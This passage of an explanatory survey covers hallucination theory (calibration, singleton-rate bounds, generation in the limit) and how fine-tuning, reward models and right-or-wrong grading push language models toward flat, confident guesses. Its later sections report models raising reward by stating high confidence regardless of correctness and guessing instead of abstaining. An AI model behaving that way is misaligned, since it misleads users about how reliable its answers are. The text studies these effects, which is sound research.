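3. Set aside the inputs on which the two disagree, and repeat step 2 until no such function remains. Answer the other inputs with $h$.

If the true rule belongs to the family and the labels contain no errors, the true rule is one of the candidates in the search. When the search ends, the true rule therefore disagrees with $h$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the remaining new inputs, so $h$ is wrong on at most that share of the batch.

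The algorithm also seldom sets aside familiar inputs. Each round sets aside a share $\varepsilon$ of the batch, so there are at most $1/\varepsilon$ rounds. A function that agrees with $h$ on $n$ training examples disagrees with it on a share of roughly $d/n$ of familiar inputs, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the family, so together the rounds set aside a share of about $d/(n\varepsilon)$ of familiar inputs. That share equals $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon = \sqrt{d/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With a VC dimension of 100 and a million examples, both the errors and the unnecessary refusals are around 1%.

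The algorithm has no such guarantee for how many unfamiliar inputs it will answer. It may refuse a whole batch of Devanagari letters, which is correct, but it may also refuse every scan from a new machine even if $h$ would have been right about them. The 1% is a share of the whole batch, not of the answers given, so if the algorithm refuses 99% of the inputs, every remaining answer could be wrong without violating the guarantee.

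Both abstention methods assume that the true labeling rule is among the candidate functions, and both fail when that rule changes. For example, every function that fits American digits well may classify a European 1 as a 7. The methods then output 7 instead of abstaining, which is the same error an ordinary classifier would make.

### Why training data alone are not enough

Two situations can have the same training data but call for different responses to the same new input, as with the vertical stroke that may be a 1 or an l. A method that uses only the training data must respond the same way in both. Unless it refuses every input, a method therefore also needs an assumption about the new inputs or a sample of them. Outlier exposure assumes that its stand-ins resemble the new inputs, and the Laplace method assumes a prior and a useful set of features. The method of Goldwasser and colleagues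 needs both a batch of new inputs and a family of rules that contains the true one.

A developer can choose the method whose assumption is easiest to check. Labeling a few hundred scans from a new machine is expensive, but it lets the developer test the classifier on the population where it will be used. A developer who collects pictures from the web instead spends almost nothing, but usually has to guess whether they resemble the inputs the classifier will receive.

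## Why a calibrated language model still states falsehoods

Suppose someone asks a language model for a birthday missing from its training data, as in the earlier example, and the model gives each of the 365 possible dates the same probability. The evidence justifies no more confidence than that, and the model is calibrated on such questions because one date in 365 is right. But a language model usually answers by sampling one continuation according to its probabilities, which produces a sentence such as "Her birthday is 12 March." Such an answer is false 364 times out of 365, and its wording doesn't indicate how improbable it was.

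A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model produces as if it were true. The sentence about 12 March is a hallucination, although the model was not overconfident. The model gave each of the 365 dates a small probability, but sampling picked one date and the sentence stated it as fact. With the same probabilities, the model could have written "I don't know her birthday, but one guess is 12 March", which would not have misled anyone.

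A weather forecaster could create the same problem. Suppose his beliefs are perfectly calibrated, and on some days he thinks the chance of rain is 30%. Instead of reporting that number, he announces "It will rain" on a random 30% of those days and "It will stay dry" on the rest. His announcements will be wrong on 42% of those days (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3).

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The three different answers suggest that the model spread its probability over many dates, though three answers are too few to tell how evenly.

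### Calibration as a match with text

A base model, a language model trained only to predict text, learns what people are likely to write. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) uses a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday to show how this differs from stating facts. A model that suggests "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna" on a phone keyboard is useful. If the same model writes the whole sentence by itself, it makes up a lunch that almost certainly never happened.

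Kalai and Vempala define calibration by comparing the probability that a model generates a statement with how often that statement occurs in the kind of text it was trained on. Roughly, a model is calibrated in this sense if the statements it generates with probability $z$ have an average frequency of $z$ in that kind of text. Earlier sections instead compared a predictor's confidence with the share of its answers that are right. Kalai and Vempala count different wordings of the same claim as one statement, because otherwise a model that predicts each word from only the previous two could count as calibrated while producing mostly gibberish.

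A model can avoid overconfidence in its answers without being calibrated as a predictor of text. For example, a model could recall every birthday in its training data and output "I don't know" for all the others. Its answers would always be right, so it would not be overconfident. But it would predict text poorly, because obituaries and biographies state people's birthdays and rarely declare them unknown. The title of Kalai and Vempala's paper refers to calibration as a match with text, so it does not imply that a model whose confidence matches its accuracy must state falsehoods.

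### Generating valid text is harder than recognizing it

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give a more general theory in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026), the successor to the 2025 preprint. They relate the errors a model makes when it generates text to the errors it would make in the simpler task of deciding whether a given text is valid.

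Let $V$ be the set of valid texts and $E$ the set of plausible errors. The training text comes from a distribution $p$ that contains no errors. The trained model is another distribution, $\hat p$, and its error rate is $\text{err} = \hat p(E)$, the probability that a text it generates is an error.

Now imagine a test in which half the items come from $p$ and half are errors picked at random from $E$. We can use the language model as a classifier by labeling a text valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the share of items that this classifier labels wrongly (the letters stand for "is it valid"). Kalai and colleagues prove that

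$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta, \qquad \delta = \bigl|\hat p(T) - p(T)\bigr|,$$

where $T$ is the set of texts above the threshold. The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. $\delta$ is a measure of miscalibration. It compares how often texts from $T$ occur in the model's output with how often they occur in real text.

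The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately.

1. Above the threshold, the classifier labels everything valid, so its mistakes are texts from $E$. Each of these makes up a share $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than $1/|E|$. The model's errors here are therefore at least twice the classifier's.
2. Below the threshold, the classifier labels everything invalid, so its mistakes are valid texts. Let $B$ be the set of texts below the threshold. Because half the test comes from $p$, twice the rate of these mistakes is $p(B)$.
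3. The model generates texts from $B$ with a probability of at least $p(B) - \delta$. Valid texts can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of this, since there are at most $|V|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest must be errors.

Adding the two parts gives the bound.

Suppose a model has never seen the birthdays of 100 people. There are 100 valid statements about their birthdays and 36,400 false ones. If the model gives every statement the same probability, 1/36,500, that probability is just below the threshold of 1/36,400, so the classifier rejects them all. It misclassifies only the valid half of the test, which makes $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ one half. No statement is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. The lower bound on the model's error rate is therefore $1 - 100/36{,}400$, or 99.725%, and its actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

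The classifier does much better on spelling. A model that has learned English spelling gives "Greetings" a far higher probability than "Greatings", even in sentences it has never seen. $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is then close to zero, and the bound allows a model that makes no spelling mistakes.

### Why training keeps δ small

A model that always outputs "I don't know" never errs, and neither does one that repeats randomly chosen training texts, which are all true by assumption. The theorem still holds for these models because their $\delta$ is large. Suppose that statements missing from the training sample make up 20% of real text. The repeating model puts all its probability on the other 80%, so its $\delta$ is 0.2 (if the possible errors outnumber the training texts). It also predicts poorly, because it gives new true statements a probability of zero and so has infinite log loss on them.

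Ordinary training pushes $\delta$ towards zero. To see why, multiply the probability of every text in $T$ by a factor $s$, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to one again. Apart from a constant, the expected log loss becomes

$$-\,p(T)\log s + \log\bigl(s\,\hat p(T) + 1 - \hat p(T)\bigr).$$

Its derivative at $s = 1$ is $\hat p(T) - p(T)$, which is $\delta$ up to sign. If $\delta$ is not zero, a slightly larger or smaller $s$ would lower the loss. Training would already have made this adjustment in a model flexible enough to allow it. Błasiok and colleagues used the same kind of argument for classifiers, and here too it concerns the loss on all text, not on the training sample.

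A small $\delta$ is a weak requirement because it concerns a single threshold, whereas expected calibration error adds up gaps at every level of confidence. Even a model that gives all texts the same probability has a $\delta$ of zero. According to Kalai and colleagues, anyone with access to the model's probabilities can estimate $\delta$ by counting the real texts and the generated texts whose probability exceeds the threshold. Base models have also proved well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, a related but different test.

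### From facts seen once to a minimum error rate

The bound becomes useful once we know how often the classifier must fail. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, this depends on how many facts are missing from the training data, which we can estimate from the same data.

Take $N$ training examples and remove one at random. The removed example is missing from the rest exactly when it occurs only once in the whole sample. If the examples are independent draws, the removed one is no different from a new one. The share of examples that occur once therefore estimates the probability that the next example will be new, called the missing mass. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. In symbols, if fact $i$ has probability $q_i$, then

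$$\mathbb{E}[\text{share seen once}] = \sum_i q_i(1-q_i)^{N-1}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{missing mass}] = \sum_i q_i(1-q_i)^{N}.$$

The two sums differ by at most $1/N$.

The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* gives the next step. The model learns nothing about a missing birthday in training, so we can treat the true date as if it were picked at random afterward. Suppose the classifier labels $k$ of the 365 dates valid for that person. It rejects the true date with probability $1 - k/365$ and accepts a random wrong date with probability $k/365$. True dates and wrong dates each make up half the test, so the classifier is wrong half the time on average for missing birthdays, whatever $k$ is. Across all questions, $2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is therefore at least roughly the missing mass, and hence at least roughly the share of facts seen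 once.

With the corrections for chance, Kalai and colleagues obtain a bound that holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta.$$

Here $\text{sr}$ is the singleton rate, the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data divided by $N$, and $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$.

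Suppose the singleton rate is 20%, each birthday has 364 wrong dates, and there are 100 million training examples. The second term is $2/364 \approx 0.0055$ and the third is $145.5/10{,}000 \approx 0.0146$. The error rate is then at least

$$0.20 - 0.0055 - 0.0146 \approx 0.18,$$

or 18%, less $\delta$. With a million examples the guarantee falls to about 8%, and with 100,000 it disappears.

No proof could raise the bound much. Kalai and colleagues describe an algorithm that recalls every answer in its training data. For other questions, it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise picks an answer at random. Its $\delta$ is zero, and in this example its error rate would be at most about 20.1%.

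The algorithm just described correctly recalls every birthday it saw only once. Its errors are on birthdays it never saw, and the 20% serves only to estimate how common those are. This singleton rate is a share of training examples, not of people. If ten examples give Einstein's birthday eight times and two other birthdays once each, the rate is 2/10, although two of the three people appear once.

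### The original version and a test of it

Kalai and Vempala proved the first bound of this kind in 2024, without questions or abstentions. For a model that generates statements freely, they showed that with 99% probability the hallucination rate is at least

$$\text{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\text{MF}$ is the share of the $n$ training facts that appear exactly once. Their main example is posts about who ate what, when, where and why. If half of such posts appear once, a calibrated model should make up about half of the ones it generates.

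This version needs an enormous number of falsehoods for every truth, which is realistic for lunches. A birthday has only 364 wrong dates, so the third term is 0.82 and the bound is uninformative. The later version was therefore an improvement for the birthday example. *Innovation* (2026) separates two conclusions from the 2024 result. The weaker is that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate, and the stronger is that its hallucination rate must be close to the missing mass.

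Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how the hallucination rate of small models varies with the share of facts that appear only once in training. They controlled how often each fact appeared. Their simplest model learned from 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and chose each item based only on the one before. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%.

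*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites these simulations as evidence that novelty in the training data drives hallucination, as Kalai and Vempala predicted. The trend is in the predicted direction, but the film model also makes errors because, after the genre "drama", it picks a year without regard to the film. Data with more one-off facts also contain more distinct films to mix up, which could produce the same trend. Miao and Kearns did not check the bound as an equation, because the strength of the relationship varied considerably with the model and the data.

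They also fine-tuned four transformers, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies. Hallucination was again lower when fewer facts appeared only once. They then deliberately miscalibrated the models by repeating some training examples. In the smaller T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times in the last stage of training cut hallucination by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, although it would have kept improving under ordinary training.

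That result fits the theory, which allows a less calibrated model to hallucinate less. But late repetition increased hallucination in both GPT-2 models, while early repetition reduced it by 8 to 10%. All four models are old and small by current standards. Miao and Kearns think repetition works by concentrating the model's probability on facts it has learned well, and they warn that the model may then produce the repeated facts too often. If they are right, part of the improvement comes from the model writing about a narrower range of things.

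### What the theory assumes

The bound with $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ holds for any model if the training text contains no errors. The singleton bound also assumes that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that each answer is chosen uniformly at random, independently of the answers to all other questions. Real facts are seldom this independent. A model trained on one twin's birthday can infer the other's, and Kalai and Vempala point out that someone who eats the same lunch every day is predictable.

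However, clues prevent hallucination only if they make one answer likely. Suppose someone's name indicates a June birthday. The model can then give each of the 30 dates a probability of 1/30, and on average 29 out of 30 sampled answers will still be false. One version of Kalai and Vempala's bound allows for some dependence, but it weakens as the most probable unseen statement becomes more probable relative to the average.

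The number of possible answers matters more. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the second term of the singleton bound is 2 and the bound is useless. This makes sense because a model that guesses on such questions is right half the time.

Real training text also contains falsehoods. If 3% of its statements were false, a model that matched the text perfectly would state falsehoods 3% of the time. Kalai and colleagues expect errors in the text to raise the hallucination rate, but their theorem does not cover text with errors. The theorem also assumes that people ask the model about things as often as the training text mentions them. If users ask about obscure people more often than that, the error rate will be higher than an estimate based on the singleton rate.

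Finally, under the theory, a model can abstain, but doing so makes it less calibrated. Suppose 20% of all questions are missing from the training data, and the text always gives an answer. A model that outputs "I don't know" to every missing question makes no errors. Its $\delta$ is 0.2, which cancels the singleton rate in the bound.

Adding more examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not be enough to make a base model abstain at the right times. A model trained to match text learns to abstain where writers do, and writers abstain when they lack the information themselves, which has little to do with what is missing from the model's training data. For example, the writer of an obituary knew the date of birth, so a model trained on obituaries tends to give a date even when its training data didn't include the correct one.

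### Spelling, capitals and invented references

The theory ties hallucination to particular kinds of fact, so it predicts that a base model should be reliable on some subjects and unreliable on others.

| Kind of statement | Does other text help? | Seen only once? | What the theory implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling of a new sentence | Yes, spelling follows patterns | Does not matter | Errors are avoidable |
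| Capital of a country | No | Almost never | Errors are avoidable |
| Birthday of an obscure person | Hardly | Often | Errors at about the singleton rate or above |
| Reference to a published book or article | Hardly | Seldom | Errors are avoidable |
| Number of Ds in a word | Yes, counting follows a rule | Does not matter | Errors come from a poor model |

The first three rows agree with experience. The fourth fits less well, because invented references were among the most notorious hallucinations. Most references appear many times because authors and publishers advertise their work. Kalai and Vempala conclude that invented references are not statistically inevitable, and suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause. A network stores references less reliably than a database would. The singleton bound is only a lower limit on errors, so extra errors do not contradict it, but it cannot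 explain them.

More data may not help at all with errors that come from a poor model. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence beginning with "He" with "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model must give them the same distribution of endings. If the two sentences are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

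In a more recent example, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. Language models receive words in fragments such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and reliably counted one D.

These cases show how hallucination is related to generalization. A model that only repeated its training text would state no falsehoods if that text were true, but it could not write anything new. To generalize, a model has to give some probability to sentences it has never seen. This produces new, correct text when the sentences follow a pattern the model has learned. For an obscure person's birthday, the unseen sentences include one true date and 364 false ones, and no pattern distinguishes them.

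### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that no language model can be free of hallucination, whatever its design or training data. They define hallucination very broadly. They assume that every input has exactly one correct output, and a model hallucinates if it fails to produce that output for even one input.

The proof uses a diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. We can list all the trained models in some family as $h_0, h_1, h_2, \dots$ and all possible inputs as $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$. We then define the correct answer to $s_0$ as anything other than the output of $h_0$, the correct answer to $s_1$ as anything other than the output of $h_1$, and so on. Every model on the list is wrong at least once. If the correct answer to each $s_i$ must differ from the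 outputs of all the models from $h_0$ to $h_i$, every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs.

The argument is valid, but it relies on a definition of the truth chosen to make the models wrong, and it doesn't show how often a user would meet an error. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, point out that infinitely many inputs can have a very small total probability. If the first input has a probability of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, then a model that is right on the first twenty inputs and wrong on all the rest makes an error about one time in a million.

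Suzuki and colleagues also prove that enough good training data can bring the probability of hallucination arbitrarily close to zero, if something is known about how long the inputs tend to be. Because they assume nothing about how the answers to different questions are related, the training data must, in the worst case, cover nearly all the questions that anyone is likely to ask. The proof answers Xu and colleagues, but it does not help a model give a birthday that is missing from its training data.

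The 2025 preprint rejects inevitability for a different reason. Kalai and colleagues describe a system made of a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers its stored questions, does arithmetic, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. Under the definition of Xu and colleagues, however, "I don't know" is an error whenever the one correct output is something else. Much of this dispute is therefore about whether abstaining counts as hallucinating. In ordinary usage it does not, and OpenAI's web page about the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, denies that hallucinations are inevitable because a model can abstain. The page still accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, since some questions have no available answer.

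According to the preprint, hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models". More precisely, the theorem concerns models with a small $\delta$, which ordinary pretraining tends to produce. Vempala, in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, sees no reason in principle why later training could not eliminate hallucination, though common scoring methods reward guessing.

### Valid outputs and full coverage

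The database and calculator avoid falsehoods by answering very little. Another line of theory examines whether a system can avoid falsehoods without giving up so many answers, and it assumes nothing about calibration. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a game in which an adversary picks a "language", an infinite set of valid strings, from a known list of candidates that may be infinite. The adversary then reveals the valid strings one by one, in any order, and must eventually reveal every one. After each step, an algorithm has to output a new string. The algorithm succeeds if, from some point on, all its outputs are valid.

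Earlier work by Mark Gold and Dana Angluin showed that an algorithm usually cannot identify the language the adversary picked. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that it can still always succeed at generating valid strings. As *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) explains, their algorithm keeps a list of candidate languages that fit the examples so far, each contained in the one before, and generates from a candidate far down the list. Eventually the true language is on the list and every candidate after it is a subset of it, so the outputs are valid.

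An algorithm can avoid errors by giving up coverage of the true language. Suppose the true language is either the set of all integers or, for some integer $a$, the set of integers from $a$ upwards, and the lowest example so far is −5. An algorithm that outputs only new numbers above −5 is always right, but if the true language is the set of all integers, it may leave out infinitely many valid numbers. An algorithm that outputs −6 is wrong if the true language starts at −5. More examples do not remove this problem, because there will always be a lowest number so far, and the true language might start there.

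*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that this conflict is general when the examples are drawn at random. If no algorithm can identify which language in a collection the valid examples come from, then no algorithm in a broad class can learn to produce only valid strings while remaining able to produce every unseen one. The class includes every system that generates text one piece at a time, as current language models do. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) independently studies the same trade-off.

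Unlike the singleton bound, these results do not need calibration or arbitrary facts. But they count a model as hallucinating if it gives any invalid string a positive probability, however small, so they do not imply that users would see many errors. They also require the model to cover every unseen valid string in the long run, which nobody requires of a real system. Kalavasis and colleagues loosened this requirement to let the model miss finitely many valid strings, but found that it was no easier to meet for models whose output eventually stops changing.

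Examples of invalid strings remove the conflict between validity and coverage. In the game with integers, an algorithm that also receives labeled invalid numbers can treat every integer as valid until it receives a counterexample. Once it has received −6 as invalid and −5 as valid, it can identify the language exactly. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that with such examples, a model can achieve both validity and full coverage for any countable list of languages. They suggest that feedback after pretraining, which can identify a model's wrong outputs, may be crucial for reducing hallucination without narrowing what the model can write, because ordinary text contains few statements labeled as false.

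## How fine-tuning and grading turn guesses into flat assertions

If a base model spreads its probability evenly over the possible dates of a birthday, as in the earlier example, 50 samples will contain many different dates, and the most common one will probably appear only twice. Each answer is a flat assertion, but the scatter shows that the model is guessing. Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, can remove this scatter while the answers remain flat assertions. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. Reinforcement learning then makes responses that earn a high reward more probable.

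### Calibration before and after post-training

The loss of calibration became widely known in 2023 through OpenAI's GPT-4. On multiple-choice exam questions, the base model's probabilities closely matched how often its answers were right. Post-training made the match worse but improved the model's scores on factuality tests.

A model's confidence in a multiple-choice answer can be read from the probability of a single letter, but the answer to an open question can be worded in many ways, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 mean Paris, the confidence is 70%.

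They ran more than 650 tests with trivia and mathematics questions, on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated in this sense, whether small or large. Many post-trained models were overconfident.

To explain this, they extend a theorem by Błasiok and colleagues to whole answers. The theorem links calibration to the absence of simple corrections that would lower the loss. If 70% of a model's responses give the same answer, but such answers are right only 60% of the time, the correction is to lower the probability of every wording of that answer. But a language model writes one word at a time, so it can make this correction only if it can estimate, before the first word, how often it would give each answer.

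The claim that training finds all the easy corrections is still a conjecture, but there is evidence for it. Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small add-on to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question alone, and the models whose distributions it predicted best were also the best calibrated. When base models wrote out their reasoning on school mathematics problems, which prevented them from predicting their answers in advance, they became underconfident. The most common answer was almost always right, but often only a modest share of the responses agreed on it.

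Reinforcement learning doesn't push a model towards calibration in this way. Suppose the evidence gives three possible answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Log loss is lowest when the model produces the answers at those rates, and it is then right $0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 38\%$ of the time. Now suppose that training instead gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is

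$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a),$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the model produces answer $a$, and $q(a)$ is the probability that $a$ is right. The sum is largest when the model always gives the first answer. Its accuracy rises to 50%, but all 50 sampled responses now agree, so its measured confidence is 100%.

Three versions of Mistral-7B fit this account. The base version and a version with only supervised fine-tuning, both trained with log loss, were better calibrated than a version also trained with direct preference optimization. That method trains a model to favour the responses that people or other models preferred, and its loss is not a proper score for answers.

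*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of six open-weight models on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.167 |
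| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 |

All six models became more accurate but worse calibrated. The average ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.22. Gemma 3 4B was right 58% of the time with an ECE of 0.42, so it must have been nearly 100% confident in almost every answer. The Brier scores also got worse for every model, so the loss of calibration outweighed the gain in accuracy.

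The post-trained figures in the table were measured using the chat format, which divides a conversation into user and assistant turns. Without that format, the average ECE was still 0.19, so most of the miscalibration came from the training itself.

MMLU is a widely used exam, and its questions may be familiar to all of these models. The table therefore shows that post-training can damage calibration even on ordinary questions, but not how much worse the damage is on questions far from the training data.

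### Confidence in an answer presented as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also gave post-trained models a question and a proposed answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They did this for each of the four options, placing the answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn.

Average confidence was higher when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn. The difference was 16 percentage points when the researchers measured confidence by the probability of the word "true", 18 points when the model output a percentage, and 27 points when it output a phrase such as "somewhat high". For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points.

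Only one option can be right, so a model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. The average total was between about 135% and 243%, depending on the method, when the answers were in the user's turn, and between 198% and 315% when they were in the assistant's turn.

This result is surprising because language models tend to agree with their users. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats an answer in its own turn as one it must have had reason to give. But the researchers inserted all four options, three of them wrong, so the model had not chosen most of these answers. An answer's place in the conversation is not evidence that it is right, so the extra confidence is unsupported. Some of the difference may come from the wording, because one prompt asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer".

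The effect suggests that an easy precaution is to paste a model's answer into the user's turn before asking how likely the answer is to be right. In these tests, this generally improved calibration, but the models remained overconfident.

### Fine-tuning on facts that the model cannot recall

People write many of the answers used in supervised fine-tuning, often using facts that the base model cannot recall. Several researchers had suspected that imitating such answers teaches a model to make things up. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with Google's PaLM 2.

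They first asked the base model each question 170 times, varying the sample questions that preceded it, and classed a fact as unknown if every answer was wrong. By this measure, 36% of the facts in their collection were unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and the harm appeared only as it learned them. A simple formula described accuracy on the test questions well:

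$$\text{accuracy in \%} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u.$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown examples the model has learned so far, each as a share of the whole training set. If half the set is unknown, a model that has learned only the known half has an accuracy of about 40.6%, which falls to about 36.4% after it learns the unknown half.

After fine-tuning, the model also failed to recall some facts it could recall before. In one run, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model only on unknown facts, then tested it on questions that the base model had answered correctly with every set of sample questions. The fine-tuned model answered 95.6% of these correctly when they stopped training at the best point, but 55.8% after 50 passes through the data. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that did not occur in the fine-tuning data.

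Stopping training early or leaving out the unknown facts avoids most of this harm. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". When half the facts in the training set were unknown, ordinary fine-tuning produced at best 43% right answers and 57% wrong ones. With the replaced answers, the model responded to 58.7% of the questions and was right on 61.8% of those. Right answers therefore fell by 7 percentage points, to 36% of all questions, and wrong answers fell by 35 points, to 22%.

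Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation for why these replacements work. A model has difficulty learning the individual answers to unfamiliar questions, but it can still lower its loss by learning what kind of answer such questions tend to have. It then gives that kind of answer by default to other unfamiliar questions. Image networks drift towards the best constant guess for their whole training set, but according to Kang and colleagues, a fine-tuned language model's default depends only on the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples.

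They tested this on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the right answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. On new questions, the less familiar the question was, the closer the model came to giving B and C a probability of 50% each.

In a second experiment, with trivia questions, they labeled the unfamiliar training examples "I don't know". The model then gave this reply more often as new questions became less familiar. When they put the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen examples, the model gave the reply about equally often to familiar and unfamiliar questions. The labels therefore have to match the gaps in that model's knowledge.

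Another process may contribute. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that learning a new fact makes the words of its answer more probable even in unrelated contexts. If so, some of the errors that Gekhman and colleagues counted may come from the model giving newly learned answers to the wrong questions, rather than from a general habit of answering. Their experiments used a single model and short answers, and did not separate these two causes.

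These results are compatible with the good calibration of fine-tuned Mistral, because Gekhman and colleagues measured accuracy, not confidence. A model could fall back on various dates and be calibrated across 50 samples, yet still state a false date as fact in nearly all of them.

### Reward models that prefer high stated confidence

Developers often cannot check every response during reinforcement learning, so they train a second network, called a reward model, to score responses. It learns from pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked whether reward models give higher scores to confident wording.

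Researchers took two copies of the same response and added a line to each stating the writer's confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. One copy got a random number from 7 to 10, and the other a number from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently gave the copy with the higher number a higher score, whether the response was good or bad. When the researchers instead used two different responses and put the high number on the worse one and the low number on the better one, the reward models scored the worse response higher much more often than they did without the numbers. A language model trained on such scores can therefore raise its score by stating high confidence, whether or not it is right.

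Leng and colleagues conclude that standard reinforcement learning made calibration worse, but their results for Llama 3 8B, one of their two models, are mixed. ECE fell in nine of twelve tests. On mathematics problems with written-out reasoning, it fell from 0.437 to 0.257, while accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. If all the miscalibration was overconfidence, average confidence is accuracy plus ECE, which rose from 98.5% to 99.6%. The model would then have become much less overconfident because its accuracy rose far more than its confidence.

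The bias is still harmful, because when a model always reports about 99% confidence, users can't tell its good answers from its bad ones. Leng and colleagues retrained the reward model to reward high stated confidence on better responses and low confidence on worse ones. This lowered ECE on the same problems by 6.4 points compared with the original reward model.

Reward models also receive unfamiliar inputs. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether answers were factually correct. When all the unfamiliar examples in the training data were correct answers, the reward model increasingly rated unfamiliar answers as correct, even when they were false. A language model can then get a high reward by making up facts that the reward model cannot check.

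### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Developers can grade questions with known answers without a reward model, but this grading can also encourage guessing. Most tests for language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at someone's birthday therefore scores 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining scores zero. Even when a model has little information, guessing gives it a higher expected score than abstaining.

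An exam can change this by subtracting $L$ points for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)L,$$

which is above zero exactly when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence $t$, we set $L/(1+L) = t$ and solve for the penalty:

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% need penalties of 1, 3 and 9 respectively. The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues misprints the penalty for 75% as 2, which corresponds to a threshold of 67%. Giving a fraction $t$ of a point for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

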